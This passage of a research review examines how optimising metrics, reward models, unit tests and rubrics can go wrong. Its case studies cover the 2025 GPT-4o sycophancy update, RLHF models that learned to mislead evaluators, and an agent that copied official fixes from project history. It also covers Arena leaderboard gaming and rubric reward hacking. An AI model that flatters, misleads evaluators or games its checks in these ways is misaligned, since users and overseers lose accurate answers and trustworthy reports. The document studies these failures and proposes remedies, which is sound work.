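- **Constraints.** A second checklist penalises unrequested additions. It applies only when the prompt calls for strict adherence, such as "no background", because a short, open prompt invites the generator to add things.
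- **A veto on known exploits.** Detectors look for garbled text and for unwanted photorealism. If one of them finds a fault, the picture loses any positive preference reward. Avoiding the fault earns nothing extra, so the generator can't collect reward just by satisfying the detectors.

The program rescales each term before adding them together, so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger. The researchers also averaged the parameters of two models, one trained with the veto and one without.

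People voted on the finished generators on Arena. The original FLUX.2-dev had a rating of 1,133, the version without the veto 1,190 and the averaged version 1,202. Each rating has a margin of error of about 13 points, so both trained versions are clearly ahead of the original, but the 12-point difference between them is too small to rank them. Since the votes came from the same site as the training data, they show that the generator learned what that site's users like.

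Nobody voted on a version trained on the preference model alone, so the evidence for each term comes from other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compared pictures from each version with the original's on 1,000 prompts. These are the trained versions' win rates:

| Reward | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena preference model only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
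| The same, with constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with the veto added | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The Gemini figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used Gemini to pick the best of five checkpoints from each run. Under both judges, the largest effect came from combining preference and faithfulness. Each did badly or made no difference alone, but together they beat the original. Limiting the constraints to strict prompts helped clearly under Gemini but hardly at all under GPT-5.4. The veto made no clear difference to the overall win rate, but the model trained with it won more often on text and faithfulness, which may be why averaging the two models helped. When the researchers rewarded the generator for passing the detectors instead of using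 a veto, Gemini's figure fell to 52.6%.

More votes helped less than one might expect. When training used the preference, faithfulness and constraint terms, a preference model fitted to 100,000 votes gave a Gemini win rate of 60.7%, compared with 64.2% for the full set. A model fitted to 10,000 votes gave 53.7%, slightly above the 50.7% from the full preference model without the other two terms.

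Ideogram 4, a stronger generator, had less room to improve. Training it on the preference model alone gave a win rate against the original of only 27% with Gemini as judge and 29% with GPT-5.4. Post-training could also badly damage its ability to render text, so all its runs included a reward for correct spelling. With the preference, faithfulness and constraint terms, its Arena rating rose from 1,204 to 1,224, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes against the original. The judges disagreed about the version trained without constraints, which Gemini preferred to the original 40% of the time and GPT-5.4 58% of the time.

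## Does training on people's own votes close the gap?

Training on people's own votes closes the gap only partly. Chatbot developers usually train on votes through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the method Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. The reward model, which learns from people's choices, can mispredict their votes. People can also vote for answers they would reject if they checked the facts or thought for longer. A better reward model fixes only the prediction errors, because even a perfect one would copy the voters' mistakes.

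### How far can a developer push a reward model?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of prediction errors. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

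As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For example, with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain is 1.25. Halving $\beta$ doubles the gain and moves the peak to 25 nats. Reaching it would take about 200 billion samples, so in practice no developer would see the decline.

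$\beta$ fell smoothly as reward models got larger. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

A KL penalty stopped the model from drifting further, much as ending training early would, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

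All these curves show one model's scores for answers optimised to score well on another model. The gold and proxy models had the same architecture and may share errors, in which case human ratings would fall more than the gold model's scores did. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with human labellers, which supports the curves' general shape but not their particular numbers.

Later work on these curves has also used models as judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 chose the better answers, and the formula from reinforcement learning fit these results too.

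### What do more votes buy?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of votes. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

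where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. If the gain grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 votes to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter. Ban and colleagues saw similarly modest returns from extra votes on images.

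The formula also suggests that the KL limit on optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the number of votes, because the votes contain too little information to justify changes beyond that limit. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-log pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

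Collecting votes in rounds may help more than collecting them all at once. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh votes before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a total gain of

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

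The last term is the benefit of the fresh votes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives this result but doesn't test it.

Collecting more votes or fresher ones won't help if the voters are fooled. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one. A reward model that fits these votes perfectly scores the wrong answer 0.41 points higher, and a million more votes of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. OpenAI's researchers leave this problem out of their experiment, but they mention an early example, a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

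### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Training had included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its account includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery those data caused. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

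The update had done well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. The company went with the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

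The user test was a weak check because it shared a bias with the training signal. Both used thumbs ratings, though the test also counted side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If people give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, an update trained on those ratings will do well in a test that counts them. The same problem arises when developers optimise one translation metric and check the result with a closely related one. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behaviour problems even when the user tests look good, and that it will add evaluations for sycophancy.

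### Can feedback training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after feedback training.

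The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, the text version of the Arena leaderboard. The programming task rewarded passing two very simple tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
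|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely got more answers right. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading models sometimes invented convincing statistics, and their reasoning was more consistent. The trained models' programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even when they failed most of the full set.

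In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input didn't include the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write convincing answers.

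The researchers repeated the training with the Arena reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. When they truncated the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy was barely better than guessing, so access to the full story accounted for most of the gain. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups.

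Wen's team replied to the critics, who published the exchange in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* The team argues that truncation is common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. It stands by its claim that the deception was unintended.

The human measurements are still good evidence that those particular models had become more misleading, but they are much weaker evidence about chatbots whose training gives them enough information to be right. The programming result is more reliable. In that experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Another experiment in the original paper also suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual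 correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Competing for votes on the Arena

Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own prompts. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for it. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version people could download was a different one. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

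The operators published more than 2,000 of the votes with the models' answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often had emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when the operators added it. Voters evidently preferred the customised answers, but we can't tell from the votes whether these were also more accurate or useful.

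*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could publish only the best score from their private variants, which is best-of-n selection with whole models instead of answers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

To show that luck alone could raise a model's ranking, they entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena's operators objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, which would imply that it wins 53% of votes against a model that is actually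 just as good.

The advantage shrinks as new votes come in after release. The operators estimate it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and say it eventually disappears. The researchers' simulation produced much larger gains, which their paper gives as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. The operators dismiss these gains because they consider the assumed spread between variants arbitrary. They also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

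Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck but not an advantage gained by appealing to voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues looked for this advantage by training three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. On a set of Arena prompts, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so the operators are right that the experiment doesn't show what would happen in the live vote. Training on more prompts of the kind people ask may also have taught the model something useful.

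### Length, style and expert raters

Training can exaggerate people's preferences, and answer length is the clearest example. OpenAI's paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions that optimised models had given very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and others (2023) in which a reward model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange led to longer but worse answers.

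Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compared what people and models favour. They asked models to write answers worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points and measured which features increased with the target score. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, length ranked first in all three tasks. In existing sets of human choices, length ranked fifth for summaries, fourth for following instructions and second for questions about documents. People often prefer longer answers, but how much they care about length depends on the task. When the same models chose between two finished answers, their priorities were much closer to people's. The study doesn't establish that training on votes caused the models' emphasis on length when writing.

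Penalising length during training doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which also used GPT-4 as the judge, a length correction didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

The Arena's operators correct for style in the ranking instead. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

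$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big)$$

where $s$ is a model's strength, $z$ lists the length and formatting of its answer, and $\gamma$ measures how much these sway voters. If voters tend to pick the longer answer whichever model wrote it, $\gamma$ absorbs that effect and long-winded models lose some of their rating. The correction changed the ranking. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added emoji and the emotional tone of the answer.

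But some answers are long because they contain more help, and correcting for length can then take away credit that a model deserves. Arena's researchers acknowledge a similar problem with tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better. Only an experiment that varied the style and kept the content fixed could separate the effect of style from that of content.

Wu and Aji came closer to that in *Style Over Substance*, where they deliberately made flawed answers and showed them to crowdworkers, experts and language models. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A false date is harder to spot than a short answer because the reader has to look it up.

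Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells human annotation, so it has an interest in making free votes look bad. In one case, the winning answer made a false claim about *The Wizard of Oz*. If the votes were a random sample and ties were rare, a coin toss would have matched the company's judgment about as often as the votes did. But even careful raters disagree, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries.

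### Which human judgment should count?

One view is that users' choices are the standard. Nobody can judge better than the user whether a joke is funny or a tone is irritating, and as Li and colleagues point out, style is part of what people prefer in an answer. Votes on people's own prompts also cover needs that test designers might never have thought of. Experts have tastes too, and may have to apply someone else's. OpenAI's testers, for instance, judge models partly by the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. A developer who overrules its users in the name of quality may be imposing its own preferences.

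The other view is that the choices that count are those people would make if they were well informed and had time to think. This doesn't have to mean that experts know best, because a quick vote can fail by the voter's own standard. Wen's evaluators were trying to find the right answer and earned more when they did, so accepting a wrong one was a mistake. Training on such approvals rewards the model for causing more of these mistakes.

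Much of the disagreement depends on whether voters would change their minds after learning more or thinking longer. Most people would presumably withdraw a vote for a program after learning that it doesn't work, so informed judgment is the better target for facts and code. Someone who likes emoji will probably still like them after an hour's reflection, so that vote should stand. But an average of all votes is a poor guide to any one person's taste, and OpenAI concedes that a single default can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

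Flattery is harder to correct with users' votes, because a user might recognise it, enjoy it and vote for it again. OpenAI justified withdrawing the update partly by citing possible harm, including emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and a user's approval doesn't show whether the model is doing harm.

Developers could measure part of the gap by asking the same people to vote twice, once quickly and once with more time, sources and a list of the answer's faults. Votes that change would show where quick feedback is misleading. Where votes stay the same and experts still object, voters and experts probably want different things, and the developer has to decide whose preference to train on.

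## Do unit tests and written rubrics avoid the problem?

Unit tests and rubrics remove some of the errors that preference models make, but training on them still rewards only what they check. A *unit test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one, so confident wording can't improve the score. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a task, like the checklists Ban and colleagues used for images, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each one. Even when a test or rubric is accurate, the qualities it leaves out can get worse during training.

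### What a passing test leaves open

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the tests use the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6. A function that returns the average passes both. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, training reinforces the wrong function as strongly as the right one. Adding a list such as 1, 2, 9 would expose the error, but tests of this kind can't show whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions.

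*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines whether code that passes tests is ready for use. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff read 15 attempts and found none that the projects could have added to their code without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each.

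In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written the patches. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The patches came from five models attempting 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

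Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The five models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so it depends a lot on the project or the reviewer.

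The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier.

Both studies measure a gap in evaluation, but they don't show that training on tests caused it, because neither compares a model trained on tests with one trained another way. A model could also have learned to write verbose code from ordinary next-word training.

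### Training on weaker and stronger tests

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did vary the training signal. They started with 17,861 software tasks whose tests distinguished the broken code from the reference fix. On 5,351 of these, a plausible but wrong patch still earned full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks, adding only checks that followed from the issue or from the software's established behaviour. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

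After 200 training steps, the model trained on stronger tests solved 59.1% of held-out SWE-bench Verified problems, while the model trained on weaker tests had not exceeded 55.5% by step 350. During training, however, the model with weaker tests appeared to have mastered more of its tasks by step 250 (40.9%, compared with 29.0% for the other), presumably because some of the patches that passed its tests were wrong.

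Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found almost no such effect on a smaller scale. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about 100 automatically generated tests per problem. After 400 training steps, across five runs of each version, the version with more tests was only 0.20 percentage points ahead on held-out problems. Yet about 48% of the programs that were rewarded under the original tests but failed the extra ones were actually wrong.

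In Zhang's data, the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they became no more common during training, which may explain why those rewards did so little harm. Longer tasks and longer training may give a model more opportunities to find wrong solutions that pass. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons are based on a single run.

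Neither experiment included human review of the code. They show that weak tests can limit a model's ability to write working programs, but not that training on tests makes code less acceptable to maintainers.

Rewarding code quality directly can fail too. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes an experiment in which a model trained only on an automatic quality score produced empty code or comments, which contain no faults for the scoring program to find. The review found no well-documented study that trained a model on a learned score for readability and maintainability and then checked the result with an independent measure.

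Stronger tests also can't show how an agent got its answer. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent ordinary access to a project's files and the internet, it cheated in 19 of 60 trials, mostly by finding the official fix in the project's history. It solved 65% of the tasks with this access, compared with 50% when the researchers removed the history and blocked the internet.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

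Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended this kind of training to questions without a single checkable answer. For each question, a language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, usually with a good reference answer to work from. Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not. The reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

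where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A unit test is the special case with one criterion and a program as the judge.

One rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient. Recommending the right dose has a weight of 5. Five other criteria, such as using the right formula and showing the steps, have a total weight of 17. Leaving aside a small penalty term, an answer that gave the wrong dose but met the other five criteria would score 17/22, or 0.77. An answer that gave only the right dose would score 0.23, though a doctor would presumably rank it higher.

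Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on scores from GPT-4o-mini. In the version that worked best, GPT-4o-mini used the whole rubric to give each answer a single score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, this model scored up to 31% higher than one trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, and no people judged the trained models' answers, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A smaller gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is harder to explain this way because those questions have fixed answers.

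### Experts preferred the plans, but found them less feasible

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) included a human evaluation in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a language model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. A frozen copy of the model from before training judged the plans. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort.

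Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

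This is good evidence that rubric training can produce text people prefer, although the plans became more complicated. The guidelines covered wasted effort, but the judge was poor at assessing it. Its efficiency scores rose during training, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, fell. So listing a quality in a rubric doesn't help much if the judge can't assess it accurately.

Plans grew much longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words. After about 120 training steps, the judge's overall score kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with it, and the plans gained superfluous details. The researchers therefore showed the experts plans from step 100. The experts' preference might have been weaker, or even reversed, if training had continued.

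### Learning to satisfy the judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. A panel of three newer models checked the same criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured how many all three panel models rejected.

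With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim.

Random errors by a judge do less damage than consistent ones because they tend to cancel out over many answers. Zhang cites work in which training was almost as effective when up to 15% of its pass-or-fail signals were randomly wrong, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is generally robust to erroneous rewards. But if a judge accepts the same vague claim every time, training keeps rewarding it.

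Using a stronger judge didn't make up for what the medical rubrics left out. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or avoiding a fault. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. During training, the answers became much longer and made more false claims. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with different weights, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

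No people compared these answers either. But language models tend to favour longer answers, so that bias can't explain why the panel preferred the original model's shorter ones. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the experts' preference for rubric-trained research plans, because Goel and colleagues limited length and stopped training early.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a similar pattern within rubrics. As the total score rises, scores for some aspects of quality fall, and models favour the aspects with the most criteria. The paper's remedy is to compare answers on each aspect separately, so that ten criteria about completeness don't outweigh one about accuracy just because there are more of them.

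### Building a metric from about 80 ratings

A developer who doesn't know which criteria matter could try to infer them from people's ratings. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this. A language model generates criteria for the task, and a search adds promising ones from a bank of 48 existing metrics. A regression then gives the most weight to those that best predict the ratings, and the system usually keeps about five. On the three datasets where the researchers varied the number of ratings, using more than about 80 brought little improvement.

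With the language model Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics agreed with people better than every alternative did on all five tasks tested, from simplifying sentences to planning trips. Its Kendall's tau ranged from 0.15 to 0.38, which means that, ignoring ties, it ranked 57% to 69% of pairs in the same order as people did. This is useful for comparing systems over many outputs, but a model trained on the metric could exploit its many errors.

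In one case study, optimising an agent for AutoMetrics worked about as well as optimising it for a checkable reward. The agent helped simulated airline customers, and a program could check whether it had succeeded. It originally succeeded on 60% of the test tasks. Optimising for the program's check raised this to 68%, and optimising for AutoMetrics raised it to 72%. The difference between the two isn't meaningful, because there were only 25 test tasks and the margins of error were 11 and 6 points.

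In the case study, Ryan and colleagues fitted the metrics to the program's own check instead of human ratings, and the optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions without changing its parameters. The case study therefore shows that a metric learned from a few examples can replace an exact check under fairly mild optimisation. Whether a metric learned from 80 people's ratings would remain reliable in full training is still untested.

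## How should one choose a training objective, and notice when it has gone wrong?

For most projects, the safest plan is to train on human-made examples first, then optimise a metric or reward model moderately, using blind human comparisons to decide when to stop. If a program can check the result, as unit tests do, that check is a good first choice of reward, but the qualities it doesn't measure still need protection. None of the common remedies makes an imperfect metric safe to maximise. Some limit how far the model moves and others reduce the reward's errors, so combining them often makes sense.

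### Limiting how far the model moves

One remedy is to keep the ordinary loss while training on the metric:

$$L = \gamma\, L_{\text{metric}} + (1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

Here $L_{\text{metric}}$ is the negative of the average score, and $\gamma$ is a weight the developer has to tune. The mixture kept Paulus and colleagues' summaries readable during ROUGE training. It requires human-made examples throughout training, and it pulls the model towards them even when people prefer the model's own outputs. It also does little to prevent fluent errors, such as the invented team mate in the Jenson Button summary.

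A KL penalty needs no references. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, where $q$ is the original model and $p$ the tuned one. The best possible $p$ has a simple form, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to study how reward errors spread:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

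where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two summaries are equally good and equally probable under the original model, but the reward model overrates one by 1 point. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model writes the overrated summary 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.2$, it does so 148 times as often. The penalty limits how strongly training acts on the error but doesn't correct it, and it holds back real improvements in the same way. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it may not limit the reward at all.

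The formula also lets a developer roughly forecast the effect of training beforehand. The developer can generate outputs from the original model, score them with both the reward model and a more trusted measure, and average the trusted scores with each output weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. If this weighted average is no higher than the unweighted one, the reward model is probably a poor target. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues forecast the rise in the reward itself, they typically needed fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt. Over-optimisation is most likely when $\beta$ is small, but forecasts are also least reliable then because a few outputs carry most of the weight.

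Early stopping is simpler: the developer saves the model at intervals and keeps the version that people like best. In OpenAI's over-optimisation experiments, early stopping did as well as a KL penalty, so it may be enough on its own. But the decision to stop must be based on something other than the reward being optimised, and stopping early can't help if quality falls from the first step.

Best-of-n selection is another way to keep the changes small. On Reddit summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short. The scores came from the reward model being optimised, so they measure how efficiently each method raises reward, not whether people prefer the summaries. Reaching the high end of the range took almost 10,000 candidates per post. Selecting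 from 16 candidates takes little compute and is a practical way to test whether people like the outputs a reward model scores highly.

### Reducing the reward model's errors

If several reward models make different mistakes, a developer can penalise outputs on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They tried taking the average score, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average:

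$$R(x,y) = \text{mean}_i\, r_i(x,y) - \lambda\, \text{variance}_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose five models score two summaries. They give the bad one 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the good one 3 each. The bad summary has the higher average, 3.4 to 3. The good summary ranks higher if we use the lowest score instead, 3 to 2, or if we subtract the variance penalty from the average with $\lambda = 0.5$, 3 to −0.5.

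With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final score by up to about 30% compared with single reward models. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among people, the gain was up to about 75%. There, the plain average still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented over-optimisation when combined with a KL weight of 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. All these scores came from a larger reward model, not from people.

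An ensemble of five requires training five reward models and scoring every output five times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by giving one reward model three output layers. This scored about as well as three full models, again with a larger model as the judge.

Ensembles can't remove mistakes that all their members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models from different pretraining runs made a better ensemble than reward models from the same run. On Reddit summaries, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, best-of-n selection with the more varied ensemble beat the original model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the less varied ensemble and 85.3% for a typical single reward model. Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute,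 however, and even the varied ensemble had shared faults. When the researchers trained models on it, summaries doubled in length, and the share of chat answers in list form rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.

Refitting the reward model to fresh human labels on the current model's outputs addresses shared mistakes more directly. The new labels cover the kinds of output that training has made common, which the original data may barely include. It makes sense to label outputs on which the reward models disagree, but also some that they all score highly, since disagreement can't reveal a shared mistake. Each round takes time and money, especially for factual text, where labellers need sources and time to check them.

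### Training directly on people's choices

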